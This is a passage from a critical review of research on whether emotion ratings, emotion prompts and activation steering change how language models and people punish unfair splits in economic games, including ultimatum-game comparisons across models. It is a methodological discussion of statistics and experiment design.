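where $X$ is the receiver's share, $M$ is the first valence rating and $Y$ is 1 if the player punishes and 0 otherwise. The mediated effect is the product $ab$, and $c'$ is the direct effect that remains.

For people, raising the receiver's share by one standard deviation (about 1.4 points) raised reported valence by 0.341 standard deviations. Each standard deviation increase in valence lowered the probability of punishing by 8.2 percentage points. Together, these give an indirect effect through valence of −2.8 percentage points. The direct effect of the share was about four times as large, at −11.8 percentage points.

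The table gives the direct effect at the average price, then the mediated effect at one standard deviation below the average price, at the average, and at one standard deviation above it.

| | Direct | Mediated, low price | Mediated, average price | Mediated, high price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.118 | −0.036 | −0.028 | −0.020 |
| o3-mini | 0.000 | −0.039 | −0.078 | −0.117 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.001 | −0.006 | −0.018 | −0.029 |
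| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.019 | −0.005 | −0.005 | −0.004 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.046 | −0.005 | −0.003 | −0.001 |

At an average price, the mediated effect was larger in people than in any model except o3-mini. DeepSeek-R1's was −0.018, about two thirds of the human figure, even though its emotion ratings were far more extreme and correlated far more closely with punishment. Its mediated effect was small because it punished nearly every unequal split, so a slightly worse split could hardly increase punishment. Almost all of DeepSeek-R1's small total effect passed through the rating, compared with about a fifth of the human effect. Its emotion therefore appears amplified when measured by the proportion mediated or by the correlation, but not when measured by the mediated effect in percentage points.

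As punishment became more expensive, the effect mediated by emotion weakened in people and GPT-3.5, strengthened in both reasoning models, and did not change reliably in DeepSeek-V3. Liu and colleagues infer that people let cost restrain their emotions, whereas simulated emotion makes the reasoning models more likely to punish when punishment is expensive.

Some of this reversal may come from measuring effects in percentage points. When punishing was free, o3-mini punished almost every unequal split, so its emotion rating, like any other factor, could make little difference. At the highest price it accepted about a third of them, so the rating could differ more clearly between the rounds it punished and those it accepted. People's punishment rate fell toward zero as the price rose, and near zero every influence on a yes-or-no choice looks smaller in percentage points. The direct effect of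 unfairness on people also shrank, from −0.136 to −0.100, as one would expect if the low punishment rate was limiting how much any factor could change it. Repeating the analysis with odds would reduce this problem.

A mediation analysis also assumes, but cannot test, that the rating influences the choice. There is reason to doubt this for the reasoning models, because an agent may decide to punish while writing out its reasoning and then report a valence that matches the decision.

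### How SHAP values divide the credit

For each group, Liu and colleagues trained a classifier, built from 200 small decision trees, to predict whether a player would punish. Its four inputs were the size of the inequality, the price of punishing, and the valence and arousal from the first rating. They then compared the influence of emotion and cost using SHAP values, which divide the classifier's prediction among its inputs.

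For any one round, the method starts from the classifier's average prediction and reveals the inputs one at a time, recording how far each moves the prediction. Because the order can matter, it averages over every possible order. The result for input $j$ is its SHAP value $\phi_j$. Liu and colleagues then converted these values into shares,

$$\hat\phi_j = \frac{\phi_j}{\sum_k |\phi_k|}$$

and averaged the absolute shares over all 61,020 rounds. The first four columns below give the results in per cent:

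| | Inequality | Price | Valence | Arousal | Emotion score | Cost score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 31 | 21 | 14 | 0.19 | −0.29 |
| o3-mini | 9 | 27 | 43 | 22 | 0.57 | −0.23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 | 21 | 41 | 22 | 0.56 | −0.18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 | 11 | 32 | 20 | 0.44 | −0.09 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54 | 28 | 14 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

The last two columns show the direction of each input's effect. For each player, Liu and colleagues correlated an input's values with its contributions to the prediction, then multiplied the input's average share by that correlation. The emotion score combines valence and arousal, and a positive score means that stronger negative feeling pushes the prediction toward punishment. A negative cost score means that a higher cost pushes the prediction away from punishment. GPT-3.5's cost score is positive because it oddly tended to punish more as the cost rose.

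On these figures, inequality and price mattered most for people, while valence mattered most for the two reasoning models. The emotion score exaggerates the gap somewhat, because it is also higher when emotion relates to punishment in the same way across individuals. People's two emotion shares add up to 35%, but their score is only 0.19, largely because higher arousal went with punishment in some people and acceptance in others. Agents were more uniform, so inconsistency lowered their scores less.

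Liu and colleagues also use the two scores to rank the models by how close they are to people, with o3-mini closest, followed by DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-3.5. The ranking measures distance relative to how much people vary. People's cost scores vary little, so small gaps in that score count heavily. By ordinary straight-line distance, DeepSeek-V3 is the closest.

The classifier for people also improved more on simple guessing than the one for GPT-3.5 did. It was right 77% of the time, compared with 65% for always guessing "accept". The GPT-3.5 classifier was right 88% of the time, but always guessing "punish" would score 86%. GPT-3.5's shares are therefore shares of very little predictive success.

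### When two inputs carry the same information

SHAP values are hard to interpret when inputs overlap. Suppose an agent always rates its emotion −50 for an unequal split and +20 for an equal one, and punishes exactly the unequal splits. The rating and the split then carry the same information. If a classifier predicts punishment with 80% probability on average and 100% in one round, SHAP divides the 20-point difference among the inputs. If the classifier's trees use the split and the rating interchangeably, each gets 10 points. If they use only the rating, it gets all 20. Both classifiers make the same predictions, so we can't tell from the agent's choices which division is right. Adding arousal as another copy would increase emotion's share, because two of the three interchangeable inputs would then be emotion ratings.

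For o3-mini, inequality received a share of only 9%, and its contributions were almost unrelated to how unequal the split was. But o3-mini's punishment rate jumped as soon as the split was unequal, so the classifier must have picked up the inequality from the emotion ratings. Liu and colleagues suggest that emotion fully transmits the effect of unfairness in o3-mini. This is possible, but a rating that merely restated the split would produce the same shares.

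Among unequal splits, the split and the price together explained only part of the variation in valence ratings: 41% for DeepSeek-V3, 26% for o3-mini, 12% for people and 8% for DeepSeek-R1. Stable differences between agents explained a further 45% of the variation in DeepSeek-R1's ratings, so much of what the split and price left unexplained reflected the persona. The classifier had no input for the persona, so any effect of the persona on punishment could show up as an effect of emotion.

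Liu and colleagues repeated the SHAP analysis on agents without personas. Valence's share for o3-mini fell from 43% to 27%, and price became the most important input at 44%. GPT-3.5's share for price also rose to 44%. Both price shares are above the human 31%, so the finding that cost matters less in all four models than in people holds only for agents with personas. For DeepSeek-R1, valence remained the most important input at 36%, and price reached 27%, still below the human share.

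Agents may simply be keeping their answers consistent. A language model generates text based on what it has already written, so an agent that has just reported a valence of −60 is likely to continue with "punish". People may also want to appear consistent, but their ratings only weakly predicted their choices. A cleaner test would be to collect the rating and the choice in separate conversations, with the same persona and split, and check whether the rating still predicted the choice.

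The same doubt applies to perceived unfairness, the self-report that Zhou and colleagues use in their main argument in ProSim. They also collected emotion ratings in the punishment game. In the part of the project on perceived unfairness, some agents received less recognition than others for the same good deeds or bore heavier burdens. Agents' willingness to help fell by 25–32% when recognition was unequal and by 19–23% when burdens were. Over thirty rounds, agents that reported more unfairness were less willing to help, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that perceived unfairness explains the decline. But the same model produced both the unfairness ratings and the willingness to help in response to the same situation, so the ratings may have accompanied the decline without causing it.

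### Similar patterns, different strength

Liu and colleagues also added the emotion ratings to their representational similarity analysis, which compared how similar choices were across combinations of split and price. When they combined ratings with choices and included only unequal splits, the correlation with the human pattern was 0.75 for o3-mini, 0.63 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.62 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.31 for GPT-3.5.

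A high figure means that rounds which resembled one another for people also did so for agents. Agents could still report stronger feelings than people, because correlations ignore the average level and spread of the ratings. Similarity also depended on the type of rating. For the first valence rating, which covered reactions to the split, it was 0.80 for o3-mini and 0.76 for DeepSeek-R1. For the valence rating after the choice, which covered feelings about the agent's own decision, it was close to zero for all four models.

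### The words in the reasoning

Finally, Liu and colleagues compared the words people used to justify their decisions with those in DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. They took the 180 most frequent words from the human justifications and the 1,000 most frequent from DeepSeek-R1. Two language models classified each word as emotion, fairness, cost or other, and the researchers reviewed any words the models disagreed on. DeepSeek-R1's list contained more emotion words than expected, and the human list contained more fairness words than expected.

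The difference is small, with a Cramér's V of 0.18 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The test statistic also implies a sample of about 1,180 items, which matches the number of words on the two lists rather than the number of times those words were used. If so, a word that appeared in nearly every justification counted the same as one that barely made the list. DeepSeek-R1's list was also more than five times as long and included much rarer words, where a model with a large vocabulary has many synonyms for anger. The comparison shows at most that DeepSeek-R1 used a wider range of emotional words, and it covers only one of the four models.

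The words used to define the cost category included "price" and "expensive". They also included "bandwidth", "latency" and "scalability", which are odd choices for this game because they have more to do with running computers than with paying to punish someone.

Word counts from DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning are more informative. The average score for angry words was 8.3 when the reasoning ended in punishment and 4.9 when it ended in acceptance. Angry words had a correlation of 0.44 with punishment, but words about unfairness had a slightly higher one, 0.49, and the two kinds of words tended to occur together. If the emotion dictionary classes words such as "unfair" or "punishment" as angry, part of the correlation between anger and punishment is a result of that classification.

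Liu and colleagues also describe an escalation in DeepSeek-R1 that they did not find in people. After the model punished, the reasoning it wrote next contained more negative words, which in turn predicted more punishment. They suggest that the model appeared to grow angrier the more it punished. A simpler explanation is that the agents' personas affected both their punishment and their wording. An agent with a punitive persona would punish and write negative words in most rounds, so punishment in one round would predict negative words in the next even without any escalation.

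## Experiments that change the emotion and watch the decision

The correlations between emotion ratings and punishment don't show whether one affects the other. An experiment can test this by changing something about the emotion while keeping the split and the price of punishing the same. Researchers have asked agents for emotion ratings in one condition and not in another, told models that they feel sad or angry, and altered the numbers inside a model while it answers. All three methods change the decisions of at least some models, but it is much less clear that they do so by changing anything like an emotion.

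### Asking for an emotion rating

In their second study, Liu and colleagues had 4,068 agents play the sixty rounds without rating their emotions. The prompt asked only for the choice and ruled out any explanation. All four models punished less often than they had with the ratings. The table shows the punishment rates that the researchers' regression implies for a typical agent at the middle of the range (halfway between a 17:13 and an 18:12 split, at a price of 4.5 points), in per cent:

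| | Without ratings | With ratings |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 68 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62 | 100 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19 | 92 |

Asking DeepSeek-V3 for ratings also changed which splits it punished. With ratings, it punished 92% of 16:14 splits. Without ratings, the regression predicts that at an average price it would punish about 1% of 16:14 splits, 21% of 17:13 splits and 91% of 18:12 splits. The model switched abruptly from accepting to punishing in both conditions, but it tolerated one or two more points of inequality without ratings. The rates without ratings are predicted rather than observed, but the fitted curve matches this model's behavior well where it can be checked. With ratings, it predicts punishment of 97% of 16:14 splits and almost no 15:15 splits.

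The system prompt says that allocations other than 15:15 are not absolutely fair. If that sentence alone explained DeepSeek-V3's punishments, the model should have punished 16:14 splits whether or not it had to rate its emotions. The sentence may still affect its decisions when combined with the ratings.

The request also made most of the models less responsive to price. Without ratings, each extra point of price lowered DeepSeek-R1's odds of punishing by about 30%. With ratings, it lowered them by about 13%. For DeepSeek-V3 the figures were 12% and 2%. o3-mini hardly changed (31% and 29%), and GPT-3.5 punished more as the price rose in both conditions. This regression assumes that price has the same effect at every split, so its figures differ from those given earlier for a middling split. (Liu and colleagues' table also seems to have swapped the labels of some of the terms for split and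 price. The figures here follow their text.)

So the way the researchers ran the main experiment partly explains both the weak response to cost and the high punishment rates. With ratings, a typical person punished about 30% of the time at the middle of the range. If ratings double people's odds of punishing, as the test described next suggests, that rate would be about 18% without them. GPT-3.5's rate without ratings was similar, at 19%. The other three models would still punish more than three times as often as people.

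### The test with people, and the arithmetic control

Liu and colleagues report that ratings increased punishment more in GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 than in people, and about as much in o3-mini as in people. In a regression that combined people and agents, ratings multiplied the odds of punishing by about 2.0 for people, 2.1 for o3-mini, 5.5 for DeepSeek-R1, 11 for DeepSeek-V3 and 170 for GPT-3.5.

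This comparison is weaker than the one in the main experiment because people and agents judged different splits. The 76 people made 15 decisions each and saw only very unequal splits, in which the divider gave away between 0.3 and 0.7 out of 3 RMB. This corresponds to splits between 27:3 and 23:7 in the 30-point game. The agents saw only equal or mildly unequal splits, the most unequal being 20:10.

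The regression had to handle that difference by assuming that the split affects everyone in the same way. This assumption works badly. Taken literally, one of the results implies that a typical person who was not asked for ratings would punish a middling split about once in 18,000 rounds. A better analysis may still rank the models in the same order, but "more than in people" is not a safe conclusion when the people were reacting to something else.

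The evidence that ratings affect people comes from 76 participants, who made five choices without ratings, then ten with ratings, then five more without. They punished about 0.29 standard deviations more in the second stage than in the first ($p = 0.013$). They also punished 0.23 standard deviations more in the last stage than in the first ($p = 0.048$), which Liu and colleagues interpret as emotion carrying over.

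Since everyone went through the stages in the same order, people might have punished more just because the game had gone on longer. A control group of 66 people helps to rule this out. They solved sums such as $X = 10 + 40$ and $Y = 15 + 35$ instead of rating their emotions, and clicked the answer on an identical grid. Their punishment did not change reliably from one stage to the next. This also suggests that clicking on a grid, or pausing before the choice, does not make people punish more.

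Liu and colleagues then compared the two groups directly. People who rated their emotions punished more than people who did sums, with $t(1418) = 3.56$ and $p = 0.0004$. The difference was 0.19 standard deviations, or at most about 10 percentage points. But the 1,418 in brackets reveals that the test treated 1,420 choices as if each came from a different person, when 142 people had made ten choices each. In the main experiment, stable differences between people accounted for about 24% of the variation in choices. If that holds here too, the standard error should be larger by a factor of about

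$$\sqrt{1 + 9 \times 0.24} \approx 1.8$$

That would reduce $t$ to about 2, which is close to the usual cutoff for statistical significance. The effect on people is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the printed $p$-value suggests.

Rating a feeling about a split makes a person think about the split for longer, while solving an unrelated sum does not, and this could also explain the difference between the emotion-rating and arithmetic groups. Asking people to rate how equal the split is would help test this, because it would direct their attention to the split without mentioning feelings. Talking about emotion also does not always make people harsher. Liu and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues which found that people who communicated their emotions in a prisoner's dilemma punished less, while those who expressed them privately did not.

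### Whether the models did the sums

Liu and colleagues seem to have run the arithmetic control only with people. A figure caption in their paper describes a version of the agents' prompt in which arithmetic problems replace the emotion ratings, but their materials include no such prompt, and they report arithmetic results only for people. The abstract of an earlier version, *Prompted to Feel, Primed to Punish*, describes this part of the project as a replication in humans.

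Without that control, the agents' behaviour could have several other explanations. The simplest is that any extra text before the choice changes the choice. GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3 began their answers with the decision unless they were asked for ratings, in which case they first wrote two numbers about the split. The reasoning models wrote out their reasoning before answering in both conditions, so the request for ratings should have affected them less, which matches the order of the effects in the combined regression.

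The wording may also have implied that feelings should matter, since the prompt with ratings included the instruction to respond "Based on your true feelings". The last example answer in both versions of the prompt was to punish, so that example alone cannot explain the difference. But only the version with ratings showed a player who felt bad, punished and felt better.

The effect was by far the largest in GPT-3.5, but it is also hard to interpret because that model had a special system message telling it to report its emotional reaction before and after each decision. Liu and colleagues must either have changed that message for the condition without ratings or have given the agents contradictory instructions. Either way, the two conditions may have differed in more than the request for ratings.

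Liu and colleagues write that an intermediate emotional state may guide the models' decisions. The experiment does not rule out the possibility that models merely inherited the link between emotion and punishment from their training text, although they write that it does. People who write that they are upset about an injustice often go on to describe doing something about it. A model that had learned this pattern would punish more after writing a negative rating, as the models did here.

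The experiment does show that asking for emotion ratings causes some models to punish more. Further conditions could narrow down the reason by having agents do the arithmetic, rate how equal the split is, or rate their emotions only after choosing. If rating emotions after choosing increased punishment as much as the original prompt did, the written rating could not be the cause, but the expectation of having to give one still could be.

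### Telling a model what it feels

Researchers can also supply the emotion. By 2024, some had told models that they were angry before a bargaining game, or asked them to imagine a snake before an investment decision. Liu and colleagues object that imposing an emotion cannot show whether a model's own reaction to a situation guides its choices. This is a fair objection, but these experiments can still test the narrower question of whether a model decides differently when it has reason to act as if it were sad, and whether the difference resembles the one in people.

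Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested this on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with its written reasoning switched on. They used emotional personas and short stories to prompt the model to simulate a particular feeling, and varied the feeling's strength by using words for milder or stronger emotion. They then gave the model tasks in which earlier studies had found that emotion changes people's decisions.

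In one task, the ultimatum game, the model responded to offers that ranged from highly to slightly unfair. It rejected them more often when the researchers had induced sadness or disgust. Studies from 2007 and 2010 had also found more rejections from sad and disgusted people. Sadness and disgust were two of the three most likely emotions before a rejection in Heffner and FeldmanHall's study.

A responder is the victim of the unfair offer, so this result does not carry over directly to the observer with 10 points. A second task comes closer to the observer's role because the model judged wrongs done to others, although it gave up nothing to punish them. The model read descriptions of legal cases and rated how much blame and punishment the people in them deserved. It chose more severe punishment after anger had been induced. Tak and colleagues list norm enforcement by third-party observers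 as a subject for later work.

The comparison with people is also limited because Tak and colleagues did not recruit human participants. They compared the direction of each effect with published studies instead, and they warn that a larger effect in the right direction is not necessarily more human-like. Some of the prompted effects were so large that the model stopped responding to anything else.

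Their gambling task shows why this matters for cost. The model chose between a sure amount $S$ and a gamble that paid $G$ with probability $p$. Tak and colleagues described its choices with

$$P(\text{gamble}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\tau\,\Delta EV + b)}}, \qquad \Delta EV = pG - S$$

where $\Delta EV$ is how much more the gamble is worth on average than the sure amount. A 10% chance of \$100 is worth \$10 on average, so against a guaranteed \$5 the difference is \$5. The number $b$ is a general inclination to gamble, and $\tau$ measures how strongly the model responds to the money at stake.

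An emotion can change either number. A fearful person might gamble less in general but still take a very good bet, which would mean a lower $b$ with $\tau$ unchanged. But when Qwen3-4B was prompted to be afraid, it almost never gambled, however good the gamble was. When prompted to be angry, it gambled more, even when the gamble was worth less than the sure amount. The prompts shifted its general inclination to gamble in the direction found in people, but also made it much less responsive to the stakes.

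Anger could likewise make an observer more willing to punish at every price, or make the observer ignore the price. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, asking DeepSeek-R1 for emotion ratings had both effects. Qwen3-4B's gambling offers some independent evidence that mentioning emotion can make a model less sensitive to a choice's cost, though the evidence comes from a different task and a single small model.

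The evidence from longer tasks is more mixed. In the Iowa Gambling Task, players learn by trial and error which choices lose money. Inducing emotions through imagined scenes did not, on average, significantly change how language-model agents played. But anger made them less sensitive to penalties for bad choices and could lead them to settle on a few options too early in the game. If this holds for punishment games, anger might reduce agents' attention to the cost of punishing while having little effect on how often they punish.

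Models may also change their decisions to match what the prompt suggests the researcher wants. In Tak and colleagues' illustration of prompting, the model calculates that the gamble has the higher expected value but declines it: "since the user wants me to show fear, I will avoid gambles." Psychologists have the same concern about people who guess the purpose of an experiment. The problem is worse with models because the prompt states the emotion outright and training rewards them for following instructions. A model that rejects more often after a sadness prompt could therefore be imitating how sad people are supposed to behave.

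### Changing a model's activations

Steering requires no instruction or mention of a feeling in the prompt. Each layer of a language model processes text by producing a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers record the activations for text about one emotion and for text about others, and find the direction in which the two sets differ. They can then shift the activations in that direction while the model answers an unrelated question.

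Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, give a typical version of the procedure. They started from descriptions of real events that had made people feel anger, joy, fear, disgust, sadness or surprise, and kept those on which other readers agreed about the emotion. For each emotion $e$ and layer $\ell$, they compared the average activations for that emotion with the average for the other five and used a statistical method to extract a main direction $s^{(\ell,e)}$. During a decision they changed the activations $h$ to

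$$\tilde{h}_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell)} + \alpha\, s^{(\ell,e)}$$

at every position $t$ in the text. The strength $\alpha$ ran from 0.6 to 1.5, and the researchers applied the change in the middle third of the model's layers.

Tak and colleagues also tried steering, with the same model and tasks as in their prompting experiment. Steering had smaller and less reliable effects than prompting, but in several tasks those effects looked more like human behaviour. When steered toward fear, the model gambled less but still took more gambles as they became more valuable. Its choices changed gradually as the steering grew stronger. The steered model's written reasoning also took on an emotional tone, whereas the prompted model reasoned calmly about what an emotion implied.

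Tak and colleagues compare this difference to two theories of how people understand one another's minds. According to the first, people apply a theory of how emotions affect behaviour; according to the second, they simulate the emotional state and see what they would do. The comparison is suggestive, but an emotional tone is weak evidence for simulation. Steering toward sad text should make a model write more sadly, and its later reasoning and decision then follow from what it has written. To separate steering's direct effect on the decision from its effect through the written reasoning, one could steer the model only while it writes the final choice, or let it reason under steering and then have an unsteered copy decide from that reasoning.

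In studies of people, anger reduces the amount they give to welfare recipients and sadness increases it, but steering Qwen3-4B toward either emotion increased the amount. Tak and colleagues suggest that the direction they used to steer the model toward anger may have mixed anger at a person with moral outrage. The distinction matters for punishment because outrage at an injustice might well lead to both generosity toward the poor and punishment of an unfair divider, while mere irritability would lead to neither.

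Lin and colleagues tested whether steering works across more models and situations. They built thousands of scenarios around seven types of game, including the ultimatum game with the model as responder. Some scenarios came from matches of the strategy games Diplomacy and StarCraft II, and others placed people with various jobs in everyday conflicts. The researchers rewrote emotional words in the answer options so that a steered model could not pick an option just because it sounded angry or sad.

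Lin and colleagues measured how far steering moved a model's choices and whether they moved in the direction expected from research on people. Steering changed choices, but inconsistently. Some models barely responded, and in others the effect did not grow steadily with stronger steering or was the opposite of the effect in people. The researchers describe the resulting behaviour as often unstable. A single result, such as Qwen3-4B's increased rejection of unfair offers, therefore needs repeating on other models before we can conclude much about models in general.

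It is also uncertain how often the steering induced the intended emotion. Lin and colleagues steered one layer at a time in several Qwen2.5 models and asked which of six emotions, or none, the model was in. At a steering strength of 1, the intended emotion became the most likely answer at 20 of 88 layers for anger, 3 for happiness and none for sadness, fear, disgust or surprise. Much stronger steering raised the highest count to 29 layers for anger, but only to 7 each for fear and disgust.

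The researchers steered many layers at once in the games, which could have a larger combined effect, so the check may understate how well the method worked. But if a model steered toward disgust accepts an insulting offer, it is still hard to tell whether disgust has no effect on its choices or the steering never produced anything like disgust.

Both steering experiments thus measured how a model responds to unfair offers made to itself, but neither measured third-party punishment.

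### Functional and felt emotion

Liu and colleagues mostly write of "emotion-like" states. Read cautiously, the phrase means that a model may have a functional emotion. This is an internal state that an event such as an unfair split sets off, and that then affects several kinds of behaviour roughly as the corresponding human emotion would. It could make a model write a lower valence rating, use angrier words and punish more, all at once. Experiments can answer whether such a state exists, because the question is about cause and effect inside the model.

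The existing experiments each test part of the link between emotion and decision. Asking a model to rate its emotions shows that the request affects the decision, but not that the model had an emotional state before it wrote the rating. Emotion prompts show that a model can connect a named emotion with suitable behaviour, which it could do from general knowledge. Steering gives the most direct evidence because it changes the model's internal activations without changing the prompt. When it works, it shows that changing activations associated with an emotion is enough to change a choice.

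Even then, pushing a model's activations toward anger might make it punish more although an unfair split never activates the anger direction in ordinary play. The missing experiment would first measure whether that direction becomes more active as the split gets worse. It would then suppress that activity and test whether punishment falls, while checking that the model can still say which player received less. If punishment fell and the model still understood the split, that would be good evidence for a functional emotion. If the model punished as before, the ratings would look more like a commentary on a decision it made by other means. Liu and colleagues call for this kind of work on the inside of models, and outside researchers could attempt it on the two DeepSeek models, which are open.

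A positive result would still not show that the model feels angry. We take a person's report of anger as evidence of a feeling partly because we know from our own experience what such reports express, and because other people have bodies and brains like ours. A language model learned to write about anger from what people had written, so we would expect it to produce convincing reports, and to have internal activity that tracks the concept of anger, whether or not it felt anything. Better steering or more accurate ratings would tell us more about what the state does, but we would expect the same results from a model that feels and one that does not.

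## The ultimatum game: how models answer unfair offers made to them

Language models playing the responder in an ultimatum game reject unfair offers anywhere from almost never to almost always. Some accept a tenth of the sum, a few have roughly the same minimum acceptable offer as people, and others reject even an equal split, which concern about unfairness cannot explain.

The responder in this game is a victim, and people punish harder as victims than as observers. If models were simply more punitive than people, they should also reject more offers than people do.

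### What it costs to say no

A responder who punishes a proposer by rejecting an offer loses the amount offered. Out of 100 points, rejecting an offer of 10 costs the responder 10 points and the proposer 90, or about 0.11 points for each point taken from the proposer. This ratio rises to 0.33 at an offer of 25, the same as for the observers in Zurich, and to 1 at an equal split. Because less fair offers also cost less to reject, rejection rates alone cannot separate the effects of unfairness and cost. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) explains that a responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer, because rejecting it leaves them with nothing.

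Rejecting a mildly unequal split also means giving up more points than punishing did in Liu and colleagues' game, where punishers gave up at most 9. A responder offered 14 of 30 points would lose 14 by rejecting, and one offered 10 would lose 10. If DeepSeek-V3 treated unequal splits as strictly in this role as it did as an observer, it would reject an offer of 45 points out of 100, which people usually accept.

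### Two early GPT models

The first results looked very similar to human behavior. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) gave five OpenAI models short stories in which one person has \$10 and offers another a share. In one story, Mr. Wagner offers Ms. Huang \$4, and the text ends with "Ms. Huang decides to". They measured how likely each model was to continue with "accept" or "reject" for every whole-dollar offer from \$0 to \$10 and for 10,000 pairs of names.

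The largest of the five models, text-davinci-002, closely matched the acceptance rates that earlier studies had found in people. It almost always predicted acceptance for offers of half or more and rarely for offers of \$0 or \$1. The smaller models predicted about the same acceptance rate whatever the offer.

The names also mattered. On average, men accepted \$2 from a woman 60% of the time, while women accepted \$2 from a man only 20% of the time. Changing two titles in the prompt moved the rejection rate by 40 percentage points, so giving a single rejection rate for a model would be misleading.

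These figures are predictions about named characters, and a model can predict people's choices well but choose differently when it plays for itself. The models may also have learned how people usually play the game from their training data. Aher and colleagues wrote new versions of their other three experiments because the models had probably seen the originals in training, but they tested the ultimatum game only in its familiar form.

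The next version of the same model, text-davinci-003, gave nearly the opposite impression. In *GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns*, Schmidt, Bonati and colleagues (2024) asked it what a responder should do with an offer of 1 to 5 euros out of 10. It hardly ever recommended rejection, and the rate peaked near 10%, which the researchers contrast with 40% in people.

The cited human average rejection rate of 16% covers the offers people make, which are mostly quite generous, so it is a poor comparison for a fixed offer of 1 euro. Responders typically reject offers below a fifth of the sum about half the time, so the gap at 1 euro is probably at least as large as the one between 10% and 40%.

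The 10% peak appeared only at a sampling temperature of 1.5, above OpenAI's default of 1. The researchers' regression implies that the model recommended rejecting a 1-euro offer about 0.2% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 3.7% at 1 and 9.7% at 1.5.

Schmidt and colleagues note that people might see the "warmer" advice as more emotional, but they also suggest a mechanical explanation, which fits the numbers remarkably well. If the model is choosing between two words, the odds at temperature $T$ are the odds at temperature 1 raised to the power $1/T$:

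$$\text{odds}_T = (\text{odds}_1)^{1/T}$$

Given a rate of 3.7% at temperature 1, this predicts about 0.15% at 0.5 and 10.2% at 1.5. The same weak inclination to recommend rejection, sampled randomly at different temperatures, can therefore explain all three rates. Liu and colleagues used a temperature of 1, so their results should be compared with the rate of about 4%, not 10%.

The model also probably did not understand what rejection costs. Schmidt and colleagues asked it ten times how much a responder has after accepting an offer of 2 euros, and it answered 7 euros eight times. When they asked how much the responder has after rejecting the offer, it was wrong every time.

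GPT-3.5-turbo, a later relative of text-davinci-003, punished in 86% of rounds as an observer in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The contrast between the two models could reflect more than the change of role, because they are different versions, text-davinci-003 was advising someone else about that person's money, and it did not have to rate any emotions. Without emotion ratings, GPT-3.5-turbo punished only about 19% of the time when the split and the price of punishing were both middling.

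### An unfair offer, and the same split with nobody to blame

Schmidt and colleagues also tested whether the model advised against unfair offers because of the unequal outcome or because of the person who proposed it. In the ultimatum version, another player offers the advisee 1 euro and keeps 9. In the comparison version, the advisee chooses whether they get 1 euro and another person gets 9, or both get nothing. The payoffs are the same in both versions, but in the comparison version nobody has acted unfairly.

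A player who only dislikes inequality should treat the two versions alike. A player who wants to punish unfair behaviour should choose nothing for both only when somebody has made the unfair offer. The regression implies these rates of advice to choose nothing for both, in per cent:

| Temperature | Another player offered 1 euro | Same split, no proposer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1.0 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
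| 1.5 | 9.7 | 1.1 |

The model had little inclination to reject offers, and that inclination depended mostly on there being a proposer. This fits punishment of a person better than inequity aversion, but the difference at the default temperature is only 3 percentage points. The main effects also changed sign when Schmidt and colleagues repeated the analysis with regressions suited to yes-or-no answers, and they advise caution about the result.

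The difference was larger when the advisee would get all 10 euros. When the advisee was choosing between this split and nothing for both players, the model recommended nothing in more than 35% of cases. When another player had offered the 10 euros, it rarely recommended rejecting the offer. The model may have treated taking everything as greedy and accepting a gift as harmless. In both comparisons, its advice depended on who was responsible for the split as well as how unequal it was.

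*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports that people found it equally appropriate to reject a low offer from a person and from a language model. They also thought it no less appropriate for a language model to reject an offer on someone's behalf than for a person to do so. Going by these judgements, a model that rejected offers as often as people do would not break a separate norm for machines.

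### Twelve models and nine fixed offers

The most informative test of responders comes from *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026), which introduced SILICA, a set of five kinds of game for checking whether groups of language-model agents behave like people. One of the five is a group game with fines. Bin Tareaf ran SILICA on twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download, all small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card.

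In the standard version of SILICA's ultimatum game, each model plays both proposer and responder, which makes its rejection rate hard to interpret. Qwen2.5-7B offers 60 of the 100 points on average, so it rarely receives an unfair offer as a responder. R1-Distill, a small model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, offers about 20. The two models' rejection rates could differ entirely because of the offers they make to themselves.

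Bin Tareaf solved this by giving every responder the same offers: 10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50 points, in twenty games each. He then repeated the schedule, changing only what a responder received for rejecting an offer, from nothing to 40 points.

A responder who only wants money accepts all nine offers in the ordinary game. In the altered game, they reject every offer up to 37, are indifferent at 40, and accept 45 and 50. Over one pass through the schedule, they earn 375 points, compared with 290 for a responder who accepts everything.

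The altered game also separates how unfair an offer is from how much the responder loses by rejecting it. An offer of 30 is equally unfair in both versions, but rejecting it loses 30 points in the ordinary game and gains 10 in the altered one. If a model's rejection rate at 30 changes between the two, the model is responding to what it gains or loses by rejecting. Almost all published accounts describe the ordinary game, so a model that only repeats what it has read about people should keep rejecting low offers and accepting offers above roughly a third of the sum, even when it would earn more by rejecting them.

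Only R1-Distill passed the test as Bin Tareaf defined it. In the altered game it rejected offers from 10 to 37 more than 95% of the time and accepted 40 and above. The table gives the thresholds of five other models, apparently meaning the highest offer each model still rejects.

| | Rejecting pays nothing | Rejecting pays 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Responder who only wants money | none | 37 |
| Qwen3-14B | 25 | 33 |
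| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 33 | 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 50 | 45 |
| Qwen3-32B | none | 30 |

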